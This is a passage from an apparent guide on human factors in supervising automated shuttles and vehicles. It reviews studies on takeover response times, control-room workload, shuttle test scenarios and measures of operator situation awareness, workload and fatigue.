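In a Wizard of Oz test, a hidden person drives while the participant treats the vehicle as automated. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with eight Dutch driving assessors in a private car. Each assessor sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel, pedals and a screen showing the road live. A professional driver in front imitated a Level 3 system for traffic jams, and an experimenter triggered takeover requests with a concealed keyboard.

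The sessions lasted 73 minutes on average, not counting training. The assessors received 88 takeover requests, 34 of them urgent, and took control another 43 times without a request. Most assessors kept watching the traffic although their instructions did not require it. In real traffic, they had reasons to intervene that a simulator programmer might not have thought of, such as other drivers' irritation at a large gap ahead.

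The experiment also shows how hard it is to keep such tests consistent. Four experimenters shared the sessions. One issued non-urgent requests relatively often, while two others more often let a situation develop, which led to many unprompted takeovers. The number of takeovers therefore depended partly on which experimenter ran the session. The information sheet had also told the assessors that the car was a Wizard of Oz vehicle, and they had to think aloud throughout, which may have helped to keep them alert. A shuttle company could reduce differences between experimenters by writing down exact trigger conditions and checking the logs after every run.

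Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers responded faster on the road than in a simulator, so simulator response times may not carry over to the street. A simulator is still the right place to start testing dangerous failures. Track tests can then check whether the operator can reach the controls in the real vehicle, and tests with a hidden driver can add ordinary traffic. Testing continues after passengers come on board, since the new rules also require manufacturers to monitor real-world performance (continuously, according to UN News (2026)). A near miss like the one at the Punggol crossing can become a scenario for the next group of operators.

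### The CityMobil experiment

*How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?* (Merat and Jamson, 2009), one of the earliest experiments on supervising automated urban vehicles, is still a useful model because its scenarios had clear cues and a clear trigger. It used the University of Leeds driving simulator to test the idea of "dual-mode" vehicles, which the CityMobil project was considering. A person would drive these vehicles on ordinary streets, and they would drive themselves on specially equipped lanes called eLanes.

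They recruited 40 people, one of whom had simulator sickness. The other 39 were between 23 and 63 years old and had used the simulator before. Each drove an urban road for about 40 minutes, half of it manually and half in the eLane. Half of the drivers began with the manual part. In the eLane, they pressed a button, took their hands off the wheel and their foot off the accelerator, and let the car drive at 40 mph. The car stayed in the centre of the lane and kept two seconds behind the car in front. The drivers were told to keep monitoring, and they could take over by braking, turning the wheel or pressing the button again.

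For most of the drive, the lead car occasionally braked gently, at 0.5 to 2 metres per second squared. In three critical events, it braked at 6 metres per second squared, more than the automation could handle. It braked because a vehicle emerged from a side road, an oncoming vehicle turned across its path or a traffic light changed to red. Drivers could see each of these developing about 3 seconds before the lead car's brake lights came on. In a fourth event, there was no lead car and a vehicle partly blocked the lane. An alarm warned of an imminent collision in all four events.

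| Measure | Manual driving | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between the lead car braking and the driver braking | 0.4 seconds | 1.90 seconds |
| Minimum time to contact with the lead car | 1.82 seconds | 1.44 seconds |
| Time to contact with the parked vehicle | 4.66 seconds | 2.62 seconds |

Time to contact is how long a vehicle would take to hit the one ahead if neither changed speed. All three differences were statistically significant.

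The extra 1.5 seconds could nearly double how hard a driver has to brake. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, two seconds behind another, when the lead car brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared. The following car has about 62 metres in which to stop. If nothing slows it until the driver brakes, a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to respond must brake at 2.9 metres per second squared or more to avoid a collision. With a delay of 1.9 seconds, the minimum rises to 5.6. Shuttle passengers would feel that difference, and anyone standing might fall.

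Drivers' responses also differed between events. During automated driving, 37 of the 39 drivers braked only after hearing the alarm when the vehicle emerged from the side road, compared with 20 at the traffic light. This is probably because a red light always means that the car in front should stop, whereas a car in a side road may well wait. If Merat and Jamson had used only the traffic light, drivers would have appeared considerably better at supervising the automation.

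Most of the drivers liked the system, although only three of the 38 who completed the questionnaire thought it helped them react faster to danger. Thirty-one found it easy to use, so confusion about the controls is unlikely to have caused the drivers' late braking.

### Separating over-reliance from underload

Merat and Jamson offered two explanations for the delay. The drivers may have trusted the system too much and deliberately waited for the alarm, or they may have been underloaded, with so little to do that their attention drifted until the alarm brought it back. Drivers who over-rely on the system need training about what the automation cannot do, but underload requires changes to the task or shift length.

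The results fit both explanations, since a driver who saw the danger and waited would have braked after the alarm, and so would one who was daydreaming. The alarm accompanied every critical event, so drivers had no reason to learn to brake without it, and the published results include no measurements of where they were looking. Some may also have anticipated the lead car's braking but expected their own car to handle it, as it had each time the lead car slowed gently. Braking time alone cannot show whether a driver failed to notice the hazard or decided not to act.

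A follow-up could vary the alarm and the workload separately. One group of drivers would have an alarm that always sounded before a critical event. The other group would learn during practice that their alarm sounded only half the time. Everyone would complete one automated drive in which they only monitored, and another in which they also named aloud any road user who might enter the lane. The naming task keeps drivers busy without taking their eyes off the road. Half of each group would do the naming drive first.

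The alarm would have to come late enough to give drivers time to brake before it. Both groups would see the same events until the alarm was due, so the researchers could compare how many drivers in each group braked before then. Eye tracking would show when each driver first looked at the hazard.

| Comparison | Expected result with over-reliance | Expected result with underload |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable alarm instead of reliable alarm | Earlier braking | Little change |
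| Naming hazards instead of only monitoring | Little change | Earlier braking |
| Eye movements with a reliable alarm and no task | An early look at the hazard, then a wait | A late look, or none |

Both explanations may be partly right, in which case both changes would help. An unreliable alarm might also make the drive more demanding, so the researchers would need to measure workload in every condition. Each drive should include at least half an hour of quiet running before the first critical event. The original automated section was a weak test of underload because it lasted only about 20 minutes and contained frequent braking. Experienced shuttle operators with a stop button would be better participants than car drivers, although a company might struggle to find enough of them for four reliable comparisons.

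### A scenario for several roles at once

Testing only the person on the vehicle can miss work that automation creates elsewhere. A Dutch simulation for the research programme Europe's Rail put drivers and control-room staff in the same scenario. The simulation covered main-line trains at GoA2, so its results are only indirect evidence for metros and shuttles.

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes seven simulation days with 26 participants: 13 traffic controllers, 6 network controllers and 7 train drivers. Traffic controllers set routes and talk to drivers, while network controllers reroute, replan and cancel trains over a larger area. A team normally had two traffic controllers, one network controller and one driver, who worked in connected rooms in Utrecht. They managed the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, which includes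 Schiphol Airport station.

Each team played two scenarios in the morning with conventional trains and repeated them in the afternoon with ATO on every train. In one scenario, several trains ran 6, 7 or 10 minutes late and delayed others. In the other, after ten minutes of normal operation, police held a train at Schiphol airport and a set of points failed at Diemen Zuid. After each session, participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

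| Role | Delays, conventional | Delays, ATO | Disruption, conventional | Disruption, ATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train driver | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controller | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controller | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Workload rose for both kinds of controller. The increase was statistically significant in the delay scenario but not in the disruption scenario. The drivers' ratings hardly changed, and only three drivers rated the delay scenario with ATO, so there is little evidence that work moved from the drivers to the controllers.

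The controllers' procedures are a better explanation. Dutch traffic controllers currently handle a delay locally by changing when the system sets a route, without changing the planned times. Trains under automatic train operation (ATO) follow the planned times, so a network controller had to change the plan itself. The planning system did not detect or resolve conflicts between trains, so staff had to do both. The controllers concluded that the arrangement as it stood was not acceptable for operational use.

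The order of the sessions complicates the comparison. Participants said the afternoon was easier because they already knew the scenarios, which should have lowered their ratings for ATO. But they also had to learn a new interface, and faults in the simulation may have added to their work. Swapping the order for half of the teams would have balanced some of these effects.

For technical reasons, the researchers also could not simulate incidents, the events that matter most for safety. They discarded the performance data because they sometimes had to pause the runs. The results therefore show how busy people felt during delays and disruptions, but not how well they would handle a failure of the automation.

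Another demonstration in the programme had some of the software that the controllers lacked. Aoun, Sehic and colleagues (2026) report in *Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment* that this software detected conflicts between trains and resolved one by adding a timing point to a train's path. It could not resolve another conflict near Schiphol, which disappeared after the train was manually reassigned to a different arrival track. Aoun and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios and repeated simulations with staff as a system develops. Rerunning the same delays with this software might show how much of the extra workload came from the missing tools.

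### How a bus test can mislead

An orderly test can still give the wrong impression. Fox and Martelaro observed a Canadian transit agency test a collision-warning system on buses at a closed facility. The drivers remained in manual control, so the trial did not test supervision, but a shuttle company could easily make the same mistakes.

The buses travelled at no more than 20 km/h, well below their usual speed in service, and each scenario had a single pedestrian. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the bus stops in about 13 metres from 20 km/h and about 37 metres from 40 km/h. A warning given 20 metres before the pedestrian would therefore seem early enough in the test but come far too late at 40 km/h.

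The tests used only one pedestrian, so the driver knew where to look. On a real route, the system might warn about a child on the left while the driver was watching a cyclist on the right. The dummies also varied little in body size, skin tone and mobility aids, and the tests rarely covered the side sensors. Even in these limited tests, the system did not consistently give timely warnings for left turns, shorter pedestrians or people using mobility aids.

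Drivers often wanted to brake as soon as they saw the dummy, but this conflicted with instructions meant to test their reaction time. They also tended to miss the visual alert because of where the panel was, and relied on a sound that came later. A run in which the driver waits for the sound is useful for checking when the system gives its warning, but it cannot show whether the warning helps, because in service that driver would already have been braking. The agency could have used separate runs for the two purposes, and let drivers brake normally in the runs that tested whether the system made them safer.

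### A scenario set for a shuttle route

The following scenarios are for a shuttle with a safety operator on board. The times are illustrative, and a company would need to calculate its own from its shuttles' speeds, stopping distances and junctions.

| Scenario and trigger | Cues beforehand | Time available | Correct response | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault: dirt blinds a side sensor, with no alarm | The shuttle passes two parked cars more closely than usual | 10 seconds before a narrow gap | Stop, inspect the sensor and report the fault | The shuttle stops before the gap and does not restart in automatic mode |
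| Lost connection: the link to the control room drops at a junction | The video call freezes | One minute before a queue forms | Keep the shuttle still and use the backup phone | The control room has the correct location within a minute |
| Blocked lane: a delivery van stops on the programmed path | Hazard lights and an open rear door | A minute or more | Check the gap, drive round manually and return to automatic mode | No contact, a look in every direction, and the correct mode afterwards |
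| Hard braking: the shuttle stops abruptly for a plastic bag | The bag blows across the road | A few seconds to check the traffic behind | Ask about injuries before restarting | The operator finds the actor who reports a sore neck |
| Passenger emergency: an actor slumps in a seat between stops | The actor mentions feeling unwell when boarding | 30 seconds to choose a stopping place | Stop where an ambulance can reach the shuttle, then call for help | The call reaches someone who can act, and the location is correct |

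The first scenario belongs in a simulator or on a track, because a shuttle with a blinded sensor should not be near the public. In the hard-braking test, the actor should be seated and belted, and the company can stand a dummy in the aisle to see what would happen to a standing passenger.

The passenger-emergency test should continue until somebody answers the call and sends help. On the American shuttles that Fox and Martelaro studied, the emergency button connected passengers to an overseas support centre instead of the local team monitoring the vehicles. An operator who pressed the button promptly could have passed a test that ended at that point.

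Operators should not know which scenario is coming, and uneventful laps should separate the staged events. Once operators can manage each event on its own, the company can combine two of them, as DGITM does with hazards and malfunctions. For example, the connection could drop while the operator is trying to get help for the passenger. The operator would then have to find the backup phone, give the location from memory and stay with the passenger while traffic builds up behind the stopped shuttle.

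## Measuring situation awareness, workload and fatigue

An operator can pass a test scenario by pressing the stop button in time, whether they had been watching a cyclist for three seconds or just happened to look up from a tablet. The button press also does not show how hard they were working or how sleepy they were. Researchers use separate methods to measure situation awareness, workload and fatigue, and some are too disruptive to use with passengers on board.

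| Method | What it measures | What the operator has to do | Use in live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Perceived workload | Rate six scales after a lap | At the final stop |
| SART | Perceived situation awareness | Rate ten items after a lap | At the final stop |
| SAGAT | Knowledge of the situation at one moment | Stop working and answer questions | None, simulator only |
| Detection response task | Spare attention | Press a button every few seconds | None, simulator or closed track only |
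| Karolinska Sleepiness Scale | Perceived sleepiness | Give one number | At stops, or before and after a shift |
| Heart rate and its variability | Physical arousal | Wear electrodes or a wristband | Yes |
| Blink duration | Physical signs of sleepiness | Wear electrodes near one eye | Short studies |
| Glance coding | Where the operator looks | Wear eye-tracking glasses | Short studies |

### Workload: the NASA Task Load Index

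The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that the American space agency developed for aviation. NASA's manual defines six scales:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and searching the task required
- Physical demand: how much pushing, turning and other activity it required
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
- Performance: how successful they think they were
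- Effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
- Frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt

Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means a bad result, and the manual warns that this has confused people.

For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the operator then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each scale's rating times its weight, divided by 15.

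An operator might rate a quiet lap and then an eventful one, on which they had to drive round a delivery van while a passenger complained about the delay.

| Scale | Weight | Quiet lap: rating | Weight × rating | Eventful lap: rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 30 | 150 | 75 | 375 |
| Temporal demand | 3 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 210 |
| Effort | 3 | 35 | 105 | 65 | 195 |
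| Performance | 2 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Frustration | 2 | 40 | 80 | 55 | 110 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 395 | | 970 |
| Score (total ÷ 15) | | | 26.3 | | 64.7 |

NASA allows one set of weights for different versions of a task if the six factors contribute in similar ways. They may not do so here, because boredom can make a quiet lap tiring. If the operator weighted the quiet lap separately and gave frustration 5, effort 4, mental demand 3, performance 2 and temporal demand 1, the same ratings would produce a score of 31.3. A company should decide whether to use shared or separate weights before it collects data.

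Many researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 23.3 and 56.7 in this example. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, timed both versions in a small online experiment. Ten people who only gave ratings took a median of 81 seconds, and seven who also chose weights took a median of 156 seconds. The average score for those seven was 65.3 with the weights and 51.8 without them. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies comparing the two versions. Some found the unweighted version more sensitive, some less and some equally so, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". A company can therefore use either version, as long as it doesn't switch between them.

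The index has no agreed score above which workload is too high, so 64.7 does not show that the operator was overloaded. Hart also warns that a very different experience just beforehand can influence the ratings. For example, a lap may seem easy after one that included a near miss. The score is most useful for comparing laps by the same operator, and the separate ratings help to explain differences between them. These ratings are particularly important for quiet laps, since Hart notes that people can report very high workload when they monitor something that seems undemanding.

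Operators can fill in the questionnaire at the final stop, or after the shift while watching a video of the lap. The video method lost little information in two simulator studies that NASA cites.

### Perceived awareness: SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has ten items, which the operator usually rates from 1 to 7 after the task. Three concern understanding of the situation, three the demand it places on attention, and four the supply of attention the person has available. The formula is:

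awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator's ratings for a quiet lap add up to 17 for understanding, 6 for demand and 16 for supply. The awareness score is 17 − (6 − 16) = 27. On a busy lap, understanding is still 17, but demand rises to 16 and supply to 20, so the score is 17 − (16 − 20) = 21. The score falls even though understanding is unchanged, because demand rose more than supply.

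Braarud (2021), in *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)*, analysed SART and NASA-TLX ratings from licensed control-room operators. SART's demand and supply ratings grouped with NASA-TLX's mental demand, temporal demand and effort, while understanding formed a separate factor. SART's total score therefore mixes awareness with workload, so it is safer to report demand, supply and understanding separately than to rely on the total.

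A more basic problem is that people rating their own awareness cannot account for what they missed. An operator who never noticed a cyclist may sincerely rate their understanding as excellent. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues add in *Situation Awareness Measurement* that people forget periods of low awareness and that their performance can influence their ratings. An operator whose lap ended well may assume they knew what was going on.

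### An experiment with both questionnaires

A recent experiment shows how these problems affect results. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 postgraduates and research staff to monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. About ten seconds into each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on the monitored vehicle from any of 8 positions around the car, or 14 around the drone, including above and below.

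Participants watched camera views on screens, wore a vest that vibrated to indicate where each hazard was, or did both. With the vest alone, the screens were off. They did three trials in each of the six conditions. After each trial they described the hazards, with no time limit, and completed SART and NASA-TLX.

| Condition | Awareness (SART total) | Understanding, per item | Demand, per item | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
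|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, screens | 21.3 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Car, vest | 23.7 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Car, both | 25.5 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Drone, screens | 16.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Drone, vest | 21.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Drone, both | 21.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

Participants rated SART items out of ten, and the workload scores appear to use the same scale. Monitoring the drone produced significantly lower awareness and higher workload than monitoring the car. With screens only, awareness was 5.3 points lower for the drone. Higher demand lowered the drone's score by 5.6 points and poorer understanding by 2.1, while a greater supply of attention raised it by 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from higher demand. In all six conditions, participants who rated demand higher also tended to report more workload, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

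The vest raised the awareness score, both alone and with the screens, without a significant increase in workload, but 18 people were too few to rule out a small increase. Participants also rated their awareness higher with the vest and blank screens than when they could see the traffic. One reason may be that the vest directly indicated the positions they had to report. Wang and colleagues did not analyse whether the participants' descriptions were correct, so the higher ratings do not show that participants knew more. A shuttle operator also has to identify a hazard and anticipate what it might do next, and a vibration on the back cannot convey this information.

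### Freeze questions: SAGAT

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know about the situation they are in. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's records. A shuttle operator might have to say whether a cyclist is behind the vehicle (perception), why the shuttle is slowing (understanding) and which road user will reach the crossing first (projection).

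Freezing the simulation to ask questions interrupts participants. In the flight simulator experiment in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, they answered 38 questions during six freezes of up to five minutes each. A company also needs a simulator, and enough questions that operators don't learn what to look for. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out that freezing is not possible in real traffic. Other traffic keeps moving even when a shuttle stops.

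SAGAT has more evidence behind it than the alternatives. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, found it more sensitive and more predictive of performance than questions asked while the task continues. The review also questioned how independent this evidence was, and noted that one way of selecting results could exaggerate the link with performance. SAGAT can also miss a brief lapse between two freezes.

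The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures situation awareness without pausing the task. The researcher telephones with a question and times the correct answers, and a delay in picking up the phone indicates high workload. A colleague in the control room could question an operator in a similar way while a shuttle waits at a stop. But asking what is behind the shuttle may prompt the operator to look, so the answer may not reflect what they knew before the question.

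In live service, a trained observer can also ride along and rate visible behaviour, such as whether the operator checks both directions before giving clearance. Salmon and colleagues question how well an observer can judge what is in someone's mind, and the operator may behave differently when watched.

### The detection response task

The detection response task measures how much attention a person has left over from their main task. In the version ISO standardised in 2016, a small light or vibration appears every three to five seconds, and the participant presses a button attached to a finger. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task is using most of the person's attention.

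A secondary response-time task works well for comparing two control panels in a simulator. If operators respond more slowly while giving clearance on one panel, that panel probably demands more thought. The task does not show what they were paying attention to, and a slow response may also come from sleepiness.

Having operators press a button at each signal is a poor way to study quiet laps. At one signal every four seconds, an operator would press the button 900 times an hour, which could relieve the boredom the researcher wants to measure. In live service, the task would also distract the operator and occupy a finger they may need for the stop button.

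### Sleepiness, heartbeats and blinks

The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) runs from 1 to 9. Ratings from 1 to 4 mean extremely alert, very alert, alert and rather alert. A 5 means neither alert nor sleepy, and a 6 means the person notices some signs of sleepiness. At 7 the person is sleepy but can stay awake without effort, at 8 staying awake takes some effort, and at 9 they are fighting sleep.

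Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, used the scale with eight safety operators in Linköping, Sweden. Every five minutes during parts of one shift, the operators rated how they had felt since the last rating. In a separate two-month study, they rated themselves only before and after each shift, because asking during the drive would have been too intrusive. For the hours in between, the researchers estimated sleepiness with a model based on time of day, time awake and time on task. A company could apply a similar model to a draft rota before anyone works it.

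A KSS rating takes seconds to collect, but it is useful only if the operator answers honestly. An operator who would lose a shift by reporting a 7 has a reason to report a 6. The scale also does not measure attention, and a wide-awake operator may be thinking about something other than the task.

Physical measures do not depend on what the operator is willing to report. Ahlström and colleagues expected sleepiness to slow the heart, lengthen blinks and increase the variation in the time between heartbeats. They measured this variation as RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For example, if four successive intervals between beats last 800, 850, 820 and 870 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −30 and 50, their squares average 1,967, and the RMSSD is the square root of that average, about 44 milliseconds. A real measurement uses several minutes of heartbeats.

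In Linköping, sleepiness ratings, blink duration and heart rate changed as expected over an hour on board, but RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, did not. Monitoring fatigue using heart rate variability alone would therefore be risky. Heart rate rises when an operator deploys a ramp or argues with a driver, which can mask the effect of sleepiness.

The operators wore electrodes on the chest to record heart activity and above and below one eye to record blinks. Wearing electrodes is reasonable for a shift but not for two months, so the longer study used a wristband. Its daily stress score combined heart rate variability, exertion and sleep, so it cannot be used to tell in which hour an operator struggled.

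### Glances, and why looking is not seeing

Eye-tracking glasses record video of the scene and mark where the wearer is looking. To judge whether operators are looking in the right places, researchers must first define those places. Ahlström and colleagues did this for six locations on the route, dividing some into zones. Where the shuttle had to give way and turn right, for example, the operator needed to look forward, left and right. They coded the direction of every glance and whether it was necessary, useful or irrelevant, then counted the necessary directions in which operators had not looked.

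Suppose an operator passes this junction six times, which requires 18 checks, and fails to look right on two passes. The missed checks are only 11% of the total but a third of those to the right, so a company that reported only the total could overlook the operator's problem with checking that side.

A count also ignores timing. The earlier junction calculation showed that a look at the traffic is out of date within seconds, so the analyst should record the time between the last look and the press of the clearance button. Doing this by hand is slow, which limits how many laps a company can study.

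Even a well-timed glance does not prove that the operator saw anything. Someone thinking about a passenger's question can look straight at a cyclist without noticing them, which Salmon and colleagues call the "look but do not see" phenomenon. People can also notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking directly at it, and Ahlström and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the glances that seemed to be missing.

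Operators can also see an object without understanding what it means. In *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024) showed 37 people short street videos as if they were driving a shuttle remotely. In some videos, a child's pushchair or scooter stood unattended near parked vehicles. Seven participants did not regard such objects as potential hazards, although a child might have been about to appear. Eye tracking alone could not have revealed this. In a simulator, a company could freeze the scene a second after the operator's glance and ask them what was there and what might happen next.

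### Predicting awareness from physiological signals

If sensors could estimate situation awareness, researchers would not have to interrupt participants to measure it. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tested this idea with 31 people who managed four tasks in a simple aircraft simulator for 24 minutes. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a set of 91. They wore an eye tracker and sensors for brain electrical activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the brain, heartbeats, breathing and skin conductance.

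The researchers built models from 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Their main measure, Q², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Level of awareness | One model with all six sensors | Six single-sensor models combined | Eye tracking and EEG models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Understanding | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
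| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals contained useful information about awareness. The researchers randomly shuffled the awareness scores 50 times and rebuilt the models, and none did as well as the models built on the real scores. But the predictions were still too rough to decide whether a particular operator was fit to continue, with an average error of about 0.6 standard deviations for total awareness.

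The models would probably perform worse with a new operator, since they were tested on people whose other trials they had been trained on. Each awareness score was also a moving average of three trials, so some test scores overlapped with scores in the training data. Smith and colleagues doubt that the models are ready for operational use. Their EEG electrodes took longer to apply than most other sensors and were sensitive to movement, which would be a problem for an operator who stands and turns in a moving shuttle.

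### Why the measures disagree

People differ in how workload affects their awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), participants operated unmanned vehicles to carry out inspections. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased, but for half of the participants it correlated with only one of the two workload measures (a rating and a secondary task). For another 30% it correlated with neither, which leaves only a fifth for whom both measures matched the overall pattern.

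Measures sometimes disagree because they assess different things. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, drawing boxes around possible hazards made the task seem easier and helped participants identify hazards, but did not significantly change how critical they thought the situations were. A display can make a pedestrian easier to spot without making the situation less dangerous.

Extra effort can also hide a problem. An operator near the end of a shift may work harder to stay attentive, so performance stays the same while the NASA-TLX workload score rises. If an operator loses track of the situation for ten seconds at a junction, a freeze question at that moment will detect this, but a rating for the whole 20-minute lap may not. Averaging several measures into one index would hide these differences, which are often what a company needs to know.

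### Choosing measures for a purpose

| Purpose | Main question | Suitable measures | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design choice, such as where to put the clearance button | Which version leaves operators better informed for less effort? | SAGAT, detection response task and NASA-TLX in a simulator, then glance coding on a track | SART totals, or operators' preferences alone |
| Trial approval | Do operators notice and handle problems throughout a shift? | Responses to staged scenarios, SAGAT in a simulator, and glance coding, KSS and NASA-TLX on the route | Low workload ratings, or one good lap |
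| Routine monitoring | Is anything getting worse for an operator or on a route? | KSS before and after shifts, occasional NASA-TLX, estimates from the rota and periodic glance coding | Wristband scores alone |

For approval, the pass mark should apply to what operators do in the scenarios, such as stopping before reaching the cyclist. Most of the other measures have no accepted pass mark, but they can help explain a failure. For example, if an operator looked at the cyclist but did not stop, better mirrors are unlikely to solve the problem.

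Routine monitoring depends on operators' cooperation. The company should agree with them beforehand who can see their sleep and heart data, and keep reports of sleepiness separate from any disciplinary process.

### A minimum protocol

The following protocol is a practical minimum for a shuttle service. The numbers of shifts and the intervals are suggestions.

1. Wait until operators know the vehicle, then measure each of them on two ordinary shifts as a baseline. If heart rate is included, record five minutes of sitting still.
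2. Before every measured shift, note hours of sleep, time awake, caffeine and a KSS rating.
3. Measure during the first and last hours of the shift. Ask for KSS at regular stops and NASA-TLX at the final stop, and code glances at the same few locations each time.
4. Log traffic, weather, passengers, interventions and breaks for every lap.
5. To test a change, have every operator work with both the old and new versions, with half of them starting with each.
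6. Repeat the measurements after one month and after three months.

In Linköping, the measured drives took place between 1:30 and 3:00 p.m. and between 4:30 and 6:00 p.m., so time at work and time of day changed together. Measuring a morning shift as well would help to separate their effects.

Repeated ratings do not make up for a small number of operators, so a study that collects 22 ratings from each of eight people still has a sample of eight, not 176. The analysis should compare each operator with their own baseline before averaging across the group. If one operator's KSS rises from 3 to 6 during a shift while another's falls from 6 to 5, the average rises from 4.5 to 5.5. This looks like mild tiredness in both, although only the first operator has become sleepier.

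## Keeping operators attentive over a shift and over months

An operator can lose track of what is happening on the street because of fatigue, which builds up during a shift; underload, which can affect even a well-rested person; or behavioural adaptation, which develops over weeks or months. A break helps with fatigue but will not undo behavioural adaptation, so a company needs to know which cause it is dealing with.

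### The Linköping operators

The most detailed evidence from a working shuttle service comes from Linköping, Sweden, where Ahlström and colleagues studied all eight operators. Three shuttles ran at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb with narrow streets. The operators were bus drivers with an average of 17 years of experience, and the shuttle manufacturers had given them four days of training. They spent 60% of their working days on the shuttles and the rest driving a city bus or tram. On the shuttles, they could normally take short breaks when they needed to.

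In May 2021, when the service was 14 months old, the researchers recorded each operator during the first and last hours of one afternoon shift. Over an hour on board, sleepiness rose by about one point on the nine-point Karolinska scale and heart rate fell by four or five beats a minute. Most operators were alert throughout, and the highest sleepiness rating was 7. Sleepiness ratings did not differ significantly between the first and last hours of the shift.

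Their eye movements were more worrying. The table shows how often they failed to look in a necessary direction at the six coded locations. The hourly columns are simple averages of the published figures for those locations.

| Required direction | Missed in the first hour | Missed in the last hour | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Right | 40% | 36% | 38% |
| Rear | 58% | 57% | 58% |

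Operators missed about as many glances at the start of the shift as at the end, which suggests that fatigue was not the main cause. Location mattered much more than time into the shift. At one intersection with a pedestrian crossing, operators failed to look behind them on about nine in ten passes. When leaving a stop where the shuttle had to give way, they missed this check about a third of the time.

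The second part of the study ran for two months in 2023, after one of the eight operators had been replaced. Operators slept less than six hours before 27% of shifts, but rated their sleepiness 7 or more at the end of only about 1%. The researchers' fatigue model predicted that sleepiness would peak above 7 in 4% of shifts. No operator reported stress. The ratings may miss some sleepiness, because two operators said in a background questionnaire that they had been severely sleepy at the wheel at least once a month during the previous year. That question covered buses and trams as well as shuttles.

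The researchers did not measure eye movements again in 2023, so the study cannot show whether the operators' habits got better or worse over the two years.

### Why the operators did not look

Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the operators may have relied too much on the shuttle to watch the sides and rear. Outside the recorded shifts, shuttles had run red lights and hit obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors, so operators had not always stepped in. These anecdotes give the suggestion some support, but an operator who was watching closely may have had too little time to react.

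Peripheral vision is another possible explanation, but it better explains missed glances to the side than to the rear, because an operator has to use a mirror or turn round to see behind.

The operators also knew the route well. They may have learned where the shuttle tended to make mistakes and saved their attention for those places. Their phone use fits this explanation, since they looked at a phone about 10% of the time at one bus stop but much less at most other locations. They also watched the shuttle's display, which helped them anticipate hard braking and slow down first. Like an alarm, the display covers only what the shuttle has detected. Knowing the route has a similar weakness, because it helps operators anticipate problems only where they have occurred before.

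A comparison with ordinary driving would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers did not record how often the same people missed rear glances when driving a city bus. If they missed 50% of them, automation would explain little of the 58%, whereas a rate of 10% would make over-reliance much more likely. A company whose operators also drive conventional buses could make this comparison with the same glasses and similar junctions.

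The researchers call their results a best-case scenario. The employer had picked the operators for their good health and dedication, scheduled their work carefully and given them opportunities to rest. A company that expands to a whole city may have to recruit less selectively and plan tighter shifts, which could make sleepiness a more serious problem than it was in Linköping. The missed glances are harder to dismiss because they occurred even under these favourable conditions.

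### Fatigue and underload within a shift

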